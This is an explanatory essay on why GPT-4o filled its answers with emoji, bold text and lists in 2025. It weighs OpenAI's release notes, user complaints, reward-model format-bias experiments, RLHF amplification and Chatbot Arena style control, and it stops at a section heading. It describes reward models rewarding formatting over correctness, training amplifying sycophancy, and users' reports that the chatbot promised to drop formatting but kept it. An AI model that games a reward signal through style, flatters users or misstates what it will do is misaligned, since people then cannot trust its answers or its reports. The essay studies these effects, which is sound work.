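# Emoji and heavy formatting in GPT-4o in 2025, and whether preference tuning caused it

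## What users reported and what OpenAI announced, January to March 2025

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program trained on text to answer what users type. OpenAI released it in May 2024, and in early 2025 it was the default model in the company's chat service, ChatGPT. After an update on 29 January 2025, many users complained that its answers had become full of emoji, bold text and bullet lists. The model writes the bold text and lists in markdown, plain-text marks such as asterisks that the chat window displays as formatting. A common explanation for the change is preference tuning, the stage of training in which a developer adjusts a model to produce answers that people, or a model that predicts people's choices, rate higher. If raters tend to prefer answers that look lively and well organised, this training would make the model produce them more often. A simpler explanation is that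 OpenAI wanted more emoji and added them deliberately.

Evidence about "GPT-4o" needs a date because OpenAI changed the model repeatedly without renaming it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists updates on 12 August, 3 September and 20 November 2024, and on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025, the last of which the company soon withdrew. Someone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT in December and again in February got two different versions and could not go back to the older one. Software developers could choose between dated versions and chatgpt-4o-latest, which was updated to match the version in ChatGPT.

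### How preference tuning works

In preference tuning, the model generates two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. During reinforcement learning, the original model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the original model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

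The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of the 1950s, connects scores with choices. If answer A has the score a and answer B the score b, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 0.5 raises that to 62%, a lead of 1 to 73%, and a lead of 2 to 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change A's chance. Training the reward model means looking for the scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

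Preference data records which answer a rater chose, but not why. Suppose raters see pairs of answers with identical content, one plain and one with emoji, and pick the emoji version 62 times in 100. A reward model fitted to those choices would give emoji a bonus of about 0.5. Reinforcement learning that only maximised this score would then add emoji every time, not 62 times in 100. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. In the idealised case, training with this penalty multiplies the odds of the emoji version by e^(0.5/β). If β is 0.1, the factor is about 148, and a model that used emoji in 10 of 100 answers would end up using them in about 94. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from OpenAI, but they show how a mild preference among raters could lead a model to use emoji in nearly every answer.

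In a May 2025 post, OpenAI described its own reinforcement learning similarly. The model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them with several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kind more likely. The signals included whether users like an answer, whether it is correct and safe, and whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour. OpenAI therefore did use people's preferences in training, but that alone does not link those preferences to emoji.

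### The two release notes

OpenAI's note of 29 January 2025 was mostly about GPT-4o's abilities. OpenAI had moved the end of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024, and reported gains in reading images and in science, mathematics and coding. The last item was headed "Increased emoji usage", with an upward-arrow emoji beside it. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o was now "a bit more enthusiastic in its emoji usage", perhaps especially if the user typed emoji too, and asked readers to "let us know what you think". It did not mention bold text, lists or any change in sentence length. The technology site Neowin covered the update at the time under the headline *OpenAI improves STEM answers in updated GPT-4o model and increases emoji use*.

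Users of OpenAI's community forum reported that the note then disappeared. In the thread *Was anyone else's experience with GPT4o completely ruined after recent Update?* the opening poster added a line saying so, with a screenshot, and another user wrote that the entry had vanished when they refreshed the page. Two users hoped this meant that OpenAI was about to reverse the update. OpenAI may only have moved the entry, because it is now in the *Model Release Notes*, whereas the opening post linked to a separate help page for ChatGPT as a whole. This is a guess, but the entry would have disappeared from the old page either way.

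OpenAI did not update GPT-4o again until 27 March, eight weeks later. This time, under the label "fuzzy" improvements, it described the model as slightly more concise, with "fewer markdown hierarchies and emojis" (markdown hierarchies are nested headings and lists), and said this made answers easier to read and less cluttered. In *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the company's shorter announcement on X, which listed "Fewer emojis" as one of four changes. Willison added that the new version had just taken second place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes.

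OpenAI said that emoji use rose in January and fell in March, but gave no figures for either change. The March reduction in headings and lists implies that there had been more of them before, but OpenAI never announced that increase or said in its March note when it happened.

### The complaints

The detailed complaints come from OpenAI's forum. The user who started the "completely ruined" thread wrote fiction with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with standing instructions and reference documents. This user reported that after the update, the answers had far too many words in bold, italics and capitals, although the instructions ruled them out, and that the problem grew worse as a conversation went on. The user also said that when asked to stop, the chatbot apologized and promised to fix the problem, but kept using the same formatting.

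The prose had also changed. The user posted passages from before and after the update. The earlier passage has two paragraphs, of 28 and 41 words, while the later one spreads 28 words over four paragraphs, one of which is only "The worst part?" The user chose both samples, and they come from different scenes, but other people described the same change. One asked for a scene in Chaucer's English and got the same short, broken lines in mock Middle English. A phrase from the first user's sample, "emotionally constipated", had appeared the night before in another user's brainstorming session, where it was unrelated to the conversation. Such coincidences suggest that the cause was a change in the model rather than one person's settings.

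The most exact report of emoji came from someone planning a story with a custom GPT called Book Creator Guide. The user said it used to write long, level-headed paragraphs but now wrote everything in bullet points, bold and italic words, and sentence fragments. The user counted 43 emoji in one answer, marked it as disliked and regenerated it. The new answer was almost identical and contained 56 emoji. Custom instructions, which ChatGPT takes into account in every conversation, made no difference.

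Bold text was just as hard to remove. In *How to deal with this annoying ever-present bold text in ChatGPT?*, a thread from about two weeks after the January update, a user described trying both custom instructions and memory, which carries stored preferences between conversations. The user wrote rules for where bold text did and did not belong, and tested each version in a new chat. The bold text came back after five or six exchanges. A reply complained that OpenAI had given no official response in those two weeks, despite negative feedback on its forum and on Reddit.

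In other threads on the forum, users reported higher figures. A contributor to *Excessive used of "bold" formatting* said up to half of an answer was in bold. They asked for a correction eight times, then opened a new conversation and had to ask four more times. In *Text and emoji formatting*, a user who wanted to discuss philosophy said 95% of the text was bold, even though ChatGPT had stored a request to use neither bold nor emoji. A reply in the same thread described emoji used as bullet points. The posters in these two threads do not say when the change began, and some of what they describe may come from a later version than January's.

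The way language models write could plausibly explain why an instruction would hold for a few exchanges and then fail. A model bases each answer on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers, and tends to continue patterns already there. One answer with bold phrases makes the next more likely to have them, while the instruction at the start becomes a shrinking part of the text. OpenAI's remark that GPT-4o used more emoji with people who typed emoji fits this explanation, though nobody in the threads tested this explanation.

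Alongside the complaints about style, users reported flat characters, a stricter filter on sexual content, muddled memories, and summaries that only repeated what they had typed. The January update changed the model's training data and abilities as well as its use of emoji, so these problems may not share a cause with the formatting or with one another.

### What Reddit posts can measure

These anecdotes show that the style existed and persisted despite instructions, but not how often users discussed it. The closest thing to a count comes from *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from December 2022 to November 2025. The researchers, at the University of California, Berkeley, excluded deleted posts, moderators' posts, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments. They then trained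 a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that picks out recurring themes, to describe each post by at most four of 128 themes. A language model named the themes and assigned posts to them. The researchers kept 86 themes after discarding those that were generic, very rare, or about images and product releases.

In 3.0% of all posts, or roughly 4,100 over the three years, users said that ChatGPT had recently got worse. That figure covers every version of ChatGPT and every kind of decline, so it can't be used to measure how common such complaints were in early 2025.

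None of the 128 themes is about emoji, bold text or the style of ChatGPT's writing. The closest is "formatting and copy-paste issues", which accounted for 0.2% of posts at its peak in May 2023 and 0.1% in November 2025. Posts about a failure to follow instructions, which would include some from users who struggled to stop ChatGPT from using bold text, rose from 1.5% in January 2023 to 4.2% in November 2025. A theme on em dashes emerged, but it applied to fewer than 0.1% of posts and the researchers dropped it.

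Little can be concluded from the gap. A topic that flares up for a few weeks can disappear into a broader theme such as anger about product updates. The ten-word minimum also excludes screenshots with short captions, which are a natural way to mock an answer full of emoji. Dai and colleagues averaged their series over 30 days and looked for turning points only at twelve major releases, which included OpenAI's o3-mini model of 31 January 2025 but not the GPT-4o update of 29 January. They note that their method suits long trends better than brief surges. They separately examined 4,898 posts from the week after the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 and found at least one of three kinds of complaint in 27.2% of them, but they published no such count for the weeks after 29 January.

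Even a perfect count of complaints would measure only how much people complained. Reddit's users are younger, better educated, and more often male and white than the public, and they post what they think is "worth posting about", which favours novelty and strong feeling. Complaints also varied with the kind of use. Among posts about companionship with ChatGPT, 6.6% also mentioned a recent decline in quality, compared with 1.0% of posts about using it for therapy. OpenAI's forum probably has a similar bias, since several of the most upset people there were writing about characters they had grown attached to.

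The complaints don't show how common the heavy style was across all of ChatGPT's answers, or how many users liked it. People who enjoyed the emoji had little reason to join a thread about a ruined product. Still, a forum user in *How i can turn off emojis?* said that some people found the emoji fun and expressive, and a critic in the "completely ruined" thread conceded that they made the chatbot friendlier in casual conversation.

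The one published figure on how common emoji were comes from a *Washington Post* analysis of more than 300,000 ChatGPT messages from June 2024 to July 2025, which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported on in November 2025. Of those messages, 70% contained an emoji and about a third contained a check mark. If those messages are roughly typical, the forum users were describing an extreme form of something common. But the period begins seven months before the January update and ends six months after it, so a single average can't show whether emoji use jumped around the time of the update.

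### Whether OpenAI chose the emoji

The user who wrote that some people found emoji fun argued that the increase was deliberate, since OpenAI had announced it, and was probably made because many people enjoy emoji in casual conversation. The person who counted 56 emoji in one answer could not imagine that anyone had done this on purpose.

The January note supports part of the first claim. OpenAI knew that the new version used more emoji, chose to release it that way, and presented the change as a feature on which it wanted opinions. It is less clear why the new version used more emoji. Staff may have set out to make GPT-4o livelier and picked training examples or instructions to do so. They may equally have trained a new version on new data and ratings, noticed in testing that it used more emoji, and reported that in the note. The wording "perhaps particularly so" reads more like an observation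 of a finished model than a design goal, but one hedge in a cheerful product announcement is weak evidence.

In August 2024, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-4o that, according to its experiments and feedback, users "tend to prefer", but admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a later habit, found in its models from GPT-5.1 onwards, of putting goblins and gremlins into metaphors. Small incentives had subtly introduced the habit, and it passed from one generation of models to the next before the company worked out where it came from. This is not evidence about GPT-4o's emoji, because the models are different, but it makes it hard to argue that a conspicuous habit of style must be intentional.

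The March update is only weak evidence about whether preference tuning caused the emoji and heavy formatting. OpenAI reduced the emoji within eight weeks and counted this as an improvement, so by then it either could control the style or was considering style when it chose between candidate versions. Neither possibility shows who or what set the emoji level in January.

A deliberate choice would explain only some of what users described. OpenAI's announcement covered emoji, but not sentences with half their words in bold or fiction in three-word paragraphs, which many of the complainants minded most. A deliberate choice is also compatible with the explanation based on preferences. If OpenAI added more emoji because users in its tests had liked them, as the forum user supposed, then people's preferences produced the change through a product decision, without a reward model learning to score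 emoji higher.

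## Experiments on how preference training rewards formatting

Preference tuning could have filled GPT-4o's answers with emoji and bold text only if the ratings used in training favoured such answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a preprint that appeared at the ACL conference in 2025, is the most thorough controlled test of whether ratings do this. It used models from 2023 and 2024. Neither this team nor later ones tested the reward models that OpenAI used for GPT-4o, so their experiments show what preference tuning can do, but any claim that it had this effect on GPT-4o is an inference.

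### The same answer with and without formatting

Zhang and colleagues had seven small open models answer prompts that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. They picked out answers with a particular feature, such as bold text, and paired each with an otherwise identical copy without it. They gave 200 pairs per feature to seven judges: GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4o, and six open preference models, which score or compare answers. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge favoured the version with the feature, counting ties as half. Format bias is a preference for formatting when the content is the same. A judge without it would score about 50%, but with only 200 pairs, chance alone could put its win rate anywhere from 43% to 57%.

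| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84% | 28% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% |

Six of the seven judges clearly favoured bold. On emoji, three open models scored above 50% and three below, though ArmoRM's 55% is within the range of chance. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with emoji in 73.5% of pairs and called the rest ties. The list figures are less certain, because the paper's more detailed counts imply 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr-Beta.

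GPT-4 Turbo's preference for emoji is the result most directly connected to OpenAI, but it would be relevant to GPT-4o only if OpenAI had used a similar model to rate answers during training.

Formatting sometimes outweighed content. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow and ranked the slightly more rigorous one higher. It reversed the ranking after Zhang and colleagues put parts of the other answer in bold. Zhang and colleagues give only two such examples, so the frequency is unknown. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) found a related weakness when crowd workers, experts and language models judged deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities made the language models better judges but did not significantly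 improve the crowd workers' judgments.

### What people chose

To measure human preferences, Zhang and colleagues compared winning and losing answers in 49,865 Chatbot Arena votes. Winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Bold text appeared in 7.61% of winners and 4.54% of losers, lists in 38.84% of winners and 31.67% of losers, and emoji in 0.73% of winners and 0.62% of losers. The researchers concluded that people do not share GPT-4's preference for emoji.

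That conclusion is too strong, because emoji were too rare in these answers to settle the matter. The percentages amount to roughly 364 winning answers with emoji and 309 losing ones, a gap nearly as large in relative terms as the one for lists. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French counterpart of Chatbot Arena, and found a small positive association for emoji (+3.5%), compared with +6.6% for lists and +19% for bold, after accounting for the other formatting features. Both sets of votes are observational, so a voter who picked an answer with bold text may have done so because the answer was better in other ways. Chatbot Arena's style control tries to reduce this problem.

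A small imbalance in the training data can produce a strong preference in a reward model. FsfairX was trained on 700,000 comparisons in which 2.40% of preferred answers and 1.74% of rejected ones contained bold. In the paired test, it favoured bold 95.5% of the time. Emoji were slightly more common in rejected answers (0.61%) than in preferred ones (0.49%), and FsfairX favoured the version without emoji in 85% of pairs. Other properties of the data may have contributed, but both preferences matched the direction of the imbalance in the data, which suggests that a tiny imbalance can decide whether a reward model rewards or penalises emoji. Outsiders therefore can't assume that OpenAI's reward models favoured emoji.

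### A few hundred biased examples

To test whether biased training data causes a preference for formatting, Zhang and colleagues added the bias themselves. They began with UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers rated by GPT-4, and removed every example with bold text or lists. A reward model trained on the remaining data preferred bold text 57.5% of the time and lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted version always labeled as better. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the preference rose to 88% for bold text and 77.5% for lists.

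The full collection had 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% of it is at most about 500. For lists, a fifth of that amount was enough to reach 71.5%. The added pairs probably had so much influence because formatting predicted the winner in every one. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so a reward model has to learn which differences mattered. The experiment shows how sensitive reward models are, but it doesn't measure how biased a typical one is, because real raters are less consistent.

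### Why training enlarges a small preference

Suppose a model uses bold in 10% of its answers, and the reward model gives bold a small bonus. The model writes five answers to the same prompt. They are about equally good because they come from the same model, so if any of them contain bold, the bonus makes one of those score highest. The chance that at least one of the five contains bold is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the model learns to imitate the highest-scoring answers, its use of bold therefore rises from 10% to 41%.

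Training on a single batch of answers stops there, but if the updated model writes five new answers to each prompt, the chance that at least one has bold is 1 − 0.59⁵, or 93%. After two rounds, bold has gone from occasional to nearly constant, although the bonus for it never changed. Real training is messier, because answers differ in quality and a model only partly imitates the winners. But a model can learn to add asterisks much more easily than it can learn more chemistry, so formatting is often the easiest way to raise the score.

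Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this for training with a penalty of strength β on moving away from the starting model. If a share p of the starting model's answers have some feature, idealised training changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(score/β) over answers with the feature, m₀ is the average over answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. The feature becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀, whether or not it improves answers. If the model never uses the feature, p(1 − p) is zero and training cannot introduce it, because this kind of training only selects from what the model already writes.

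Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with two common training methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model and keeps each update small. DPO can run offline, using answers collected once at the start, or online, using new answers collected from the updated model in each round. PPO also works online. All the runs below started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used a reward model with added bias towards bold text and lists.

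| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Online DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Offline and online DPO used the same number of prompts, about 60,000, but the online model used bold in six times as many answers. After its first 20,000 prompts, it used bold about as often as the finished offline model, so most of the extra formatting came from later rounds of training on newly generated answers.

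The last two columns show why a developer might not notice a problem. Online DPO more than tripled the score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's. The benchmark corrects for length but not for bold or lists, which GPT-4 favours. Accuracy on school maths problems rose by less than four points with online DPO and fell with PPO.

The added bias makes this experiment somewhat artificial, but two models from other teams suggest that ordinary preference data can have the same effect. Both had the same starting point, but one used bold in 41.5% of its answers and the other in 7.85%, which also shows how much the result depends on the details of training. Zhang and colleagues ran their training experiments only on bold and lists, so extending the results to emoji assumes that the same mechanism applies.

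The later OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins also came from a reward for style. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers mentioning goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The habit then spread to answers without the personality, and some of the model's own answers mentioning goblins ended up in later training data.

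### When formatting helps the reader

A numbered list can make instructions easier to follow, and bold can help a reader find the main point. If people find formatted answers more useful, a reward model that scores them higher is working correctly. The paired test can't rule out that the higher scores reflect usefulness, because removing the formatting from an answer written as a list may leave text that is worse than ordinary prose.

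*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared preference models with people on the same pairs of answers. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice) or vagueness. It then rewrote each result without the feature, so that both versions were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The preference models picked the version with a list 89.5% of the time. That rate alone overstates their bias, because the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, the lowest figure for any feature. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half.

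Much of the preference for lists therefore comes from people, at least for the questions in this test, which were single English sentences such as a request for the health benefits of exercise. Lists suit such questions much better than they suit a scene in a novel or a conversation about philosophy, the kinds of use that prompted many of the complaints about GPT-4o. A reward model could learn to favor lists from quick factual questions and then reward them in fiction. Raters also see only one pair of answers at a time, so they may like an emoji that would irritate them after fifty answers.

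Length is similarly hard to separate from qualities that readers want. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, told three language models to be concise and had an AI judge compare their answers with ones written without that instruction. The judge rated the concise answer as more expert 25.6% of the time.

The objection is weaker when the formatted answer is wrong, because formatting doesn't make a wrong answer better for the reader. The RM-Bench benchmark, described in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Its hard section pairs a correct answer in a plainer style with an incorrect one in a more elaborate style. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on this section and found that they picked the correct answer 52.5% of the time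 on average, little better than chance.

Liu and colleagues also collected Chatbot Arena votes in which the preferred answer was shorter and had no more formatting than the other. The reward models agreed with the voter in only 20% to 51% of cases. But a model that had correctly learned what the average voter likes would also do badly on these votes, because they are exceptions, so RM-Bench is better evidence of error.

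### Removing the bias

Zhang and colleagues reduced format bias by giving the reward model two outputs, a quality score q and a format score f. Training fits the sum of the two to people's choices, as in an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, and adds a term to the quantity it minimises:

λ(|ρ(q, n)| − ρ(f, n))

Here n is the number of bold words or list items, ρ is the correlation across a batch of answers, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The term pushes q to be unrelated to formatting and f to follow it closely, so the format score can be discarded afterwards. Bold was so rare that many batches contained none, which made the correlation unstable and initially reduced accuracy. Grouping formatted examples together, and skipping the term when a batch had none, solved most of the problem.

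The correction cut the preference for bold from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%. Average accuracy on the four parts of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from about 84% to 86%. Deleting every pair with formatted answers removed the bias equally well, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy to 78%. So a developer who knew about format bias in 2024 could have reduced it with little downside. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) later brought both preferences close to 50% by another method.

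OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several biases other than a preference for lists, and its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. This brought reward models closer to human judgments on jargon, vagueness and length. On lists, however, the rate of disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the models had already matched people and now chose lists less often than people did.

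More recent methods edit reward models after training. *SteerRM* (2026) found that different reward models represent formatting such as bold markers in similar ways in their early layers, so a correction for one can carry over to another. Liu and colleagues' method adjusts only the last step, which turns the model's internal representation into a score. On average, it raised agreement with the voters who chose plainer answers by 18 points, though at least two of the five models still agreed with those voters less than half the time.

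### Habits from earlier stages of training

A model can also pick up habits during supervised fine-tuning, the stage before preference tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three open models whose developers had published the intermediate versions, using three tests per model for a total of nine comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

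Human ratings also favour agreement less than the usual explanation assumes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human choices. In the Chatbot Arena data, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral claims, however, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for a collection called Community Alignment leaned slightly the other way. The team also trained a small model with an AI judge. Scoring rules that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy made the model agree inappropriately about three percentage points more often than rules that played those values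 down. Developers' instructions to a judge can therefore push a model towards agreement, as users' votes can.

The training runs by Zhang and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much formatting came from supervised fine-tuning and how much from preference tuning. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model already used lists in 27% of its answers, and online training roughly doubled that. Bold text went from almost nothing to about a quarter of answers, so nearly all of it came from preference tuning with the biased reward model. OpenAI has not published the intermediate versions of GPT-4o needed to make the same comparison for emoji, so the emoji could have come from either stage.

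## What votes on Chatbot Arena show about style

A popular explanation for GPT-4o's emoji and bold text is that OpenAI was competing for votes on Chatbot Arena. A visitor to the site types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". The site then reveals which models wrote the answers. LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in 2023, and it later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025 investors were using the site's scores to judge billions of dollars of investment.

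The leaderboard applies the Bradley-Terry formula to models instead of single answers, using logistic regression to fit one score per model to the recorded votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the site sets the scale by fixing one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and scoring the others relative to it. The points follow the Elo scale used in chess, so a 30-point lead corresponds to winning about 54% of votes. Each vote counts the same, whether the voter preferred an answer for its more accurate code or its tidier list.

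### How style control works

In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, which estimates how models would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting. It adds four features to the regression: the length of the answer and its numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

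Here a and b are the models' scores, each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's, and each γ is a coefficient for how strongly that feature sways voters. For length, the feature is

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS counts length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. It divides the difference between two answers' lengths by their sum, which makes the difference proportional. A gap of 20 tokens therefore comes to 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

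Suppose two equally good models write answers of 500 and 300 tokens, and take a made-up length coefficient of 1. The length feature is the difference divided by the total, 200/800 or 0.25, and the formula gives the longer answer 56% of the votes. Ordinary scoring would credit the extra wins to the model's quality, while style control attributes them to length.

The regression can separate the effect of a model from the effect of its style because no model writes the same way every time. In votes between models A and B, A's answer is sometimes longer and sometimes shorter. If A does better when its answer is longer, the coefficient for length goes up, and A gets less credit for the votes it wins with long answers.

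### What changed in the rankings

Length mattered far more than formatting. After rescaling the features to make them comparable, LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If LMSYS rescaled in the usual way, by dividing by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer would win 56% of votes against one from an equally good model, while an answer that differed only in having one standard deviation more bold would win 50.5%.

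When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficients rose to 0.111 for lists, 0.056 for bold and 0.044 for headers. On the same assumption about rescaling, an answer one standard deviation ahead on all three would win 55% of votes, compared with 52% when length is included. So most of the apparent advantage of formatted answers came from their being longer. Length may also explain most of the link that Zhang and colleagues found between formatting and winning votes.

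The table shows some August 2024 ranks before and after adjusting for all four features. Models can share a rank. "Hard prompts" is a subset of more demanding requests.

| Model | Overall | Overall, adjusted | Hard prompts | Hard prompts, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
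| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, small models that had shared sixth place with much larger ones, fell the most. Anthropic's Claude models rose. LMSYS wrote that Llama-3.1-405B also rose substantially, but the model gained only one place on hard prompts and none overall. The version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT stayed first in both rankings, so its position in 2024 did not depend on long or heavily formatted answers.

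LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational. An answer may be longer because it contains more information, or because it explains the reasoning, which can also make it more accurate. Style control would then remove some real quality along with the style. LMSYS said it wanted to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and markdown directly.

### Emoji and tone

The original version of style control did not account for emoji. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emoji and the tone of the answers. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five levels, from very negative to very positive.

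The coefficient for emoji was −0.0039, compared with 0.2381 for length. By the same conversion as before, an answer one standard deviation ahead in emoji would win 49.9% of votes. When LMArena left length and formatting out of the regression, the emoji coefficient was still only −0.0048. LMArena published no margin of error, but an effect this small would make no practical difference to a model's rank.

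Tone mattered more. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These raw win rates don't account for differences in model strength. LMArena had observed that recent models seemed more expressive than older ones, and recent models are usually better, so some of the 64% may be due to their ability. In the regression, which accounts for each model's strength, the coefficient for a very positive tone was 0.0285, about an eighth of the coefficient for length. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which LMArena attributed to requests such as "Roast me".

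Adding tone and emoji to the adjustment changed the ranking again. xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

The emoji result is the most direct evidence on whether emoji won votes, but if emoji help make an answer seem very positive, the regression may attribute their effect to tone. LMArena's sample of a very positive answer, about James Dean's dog, has several emoji. The coefficient shows that emoji added almost nothing once tone was taken into account, but it doesn't show the effect of adding emoji to an otherwise identical answer. A regression with emoji but without tone would have been more informative, but LMArena did not publish one. The French votes described earlier did show a small positive association for emoji.

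The formula is also a poor measure of extreme use. If LMArena calculated the emoji feature the way LMSYS had published for length, an answer with one emoji and an answer with 56 would both get a value of 1 when compared with an answer that has none. But a voter who likes a single smiley may hate an answer with 56 emoji, the number a forum user counted in one answer.

An average can also hide disagreement among voters. Suppose half of them pick the version with emoji 62% of the time, and the other half pick it 38% of the time. Overall it wins half the votes and the emoji coefficient is zero, although both groups have a preference. The average would give a developer no reason to add emoji, but the first group's votes alone would.

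Chatbot Arena votes also cover few of the situations that annoyed GPT-4o's users most. In LMArena's analysis of votes from April to July 2025, creative writing made up 11.7% of new prompts, and conversations with several turns made up 17.8%. If a user continues after voting, the site brings in two new models and gives them the winning answer as context. The user therefore rarely sees GPT-4o build on its own earlier answers, whereas forum users saw the bold text return over several exchanges. GPT-4o's results barely changed in these later rounds, but that is weak evidence of how its style develops when it is the only model in the conversation.

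### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's April 2025 entry is the clearest case of a company tuning a model for these votes. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open model but had put a different version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, on the leaderboard. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that this version was optimised for chat and that the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants.

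LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, added the version Meta had released publicly, and tightened its rules. The experimental model fell after the adjustment for style and tone, which suggests that it had won some of its votes through presentation. The case shows that a developer can tune a model for the leaderboard, as one did within weeks of the GPT-4o updates.

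People who downloaded Maverick got a different model from the one that had competed on Chatbot Arena, whereas the GPT-4o model that competed, chatgpt-4o-latest, was also the one in ChatGPT. If OpenAI had tuned that model to win votes, ChatGPT's users would have seen the effects.

### When style control became the default

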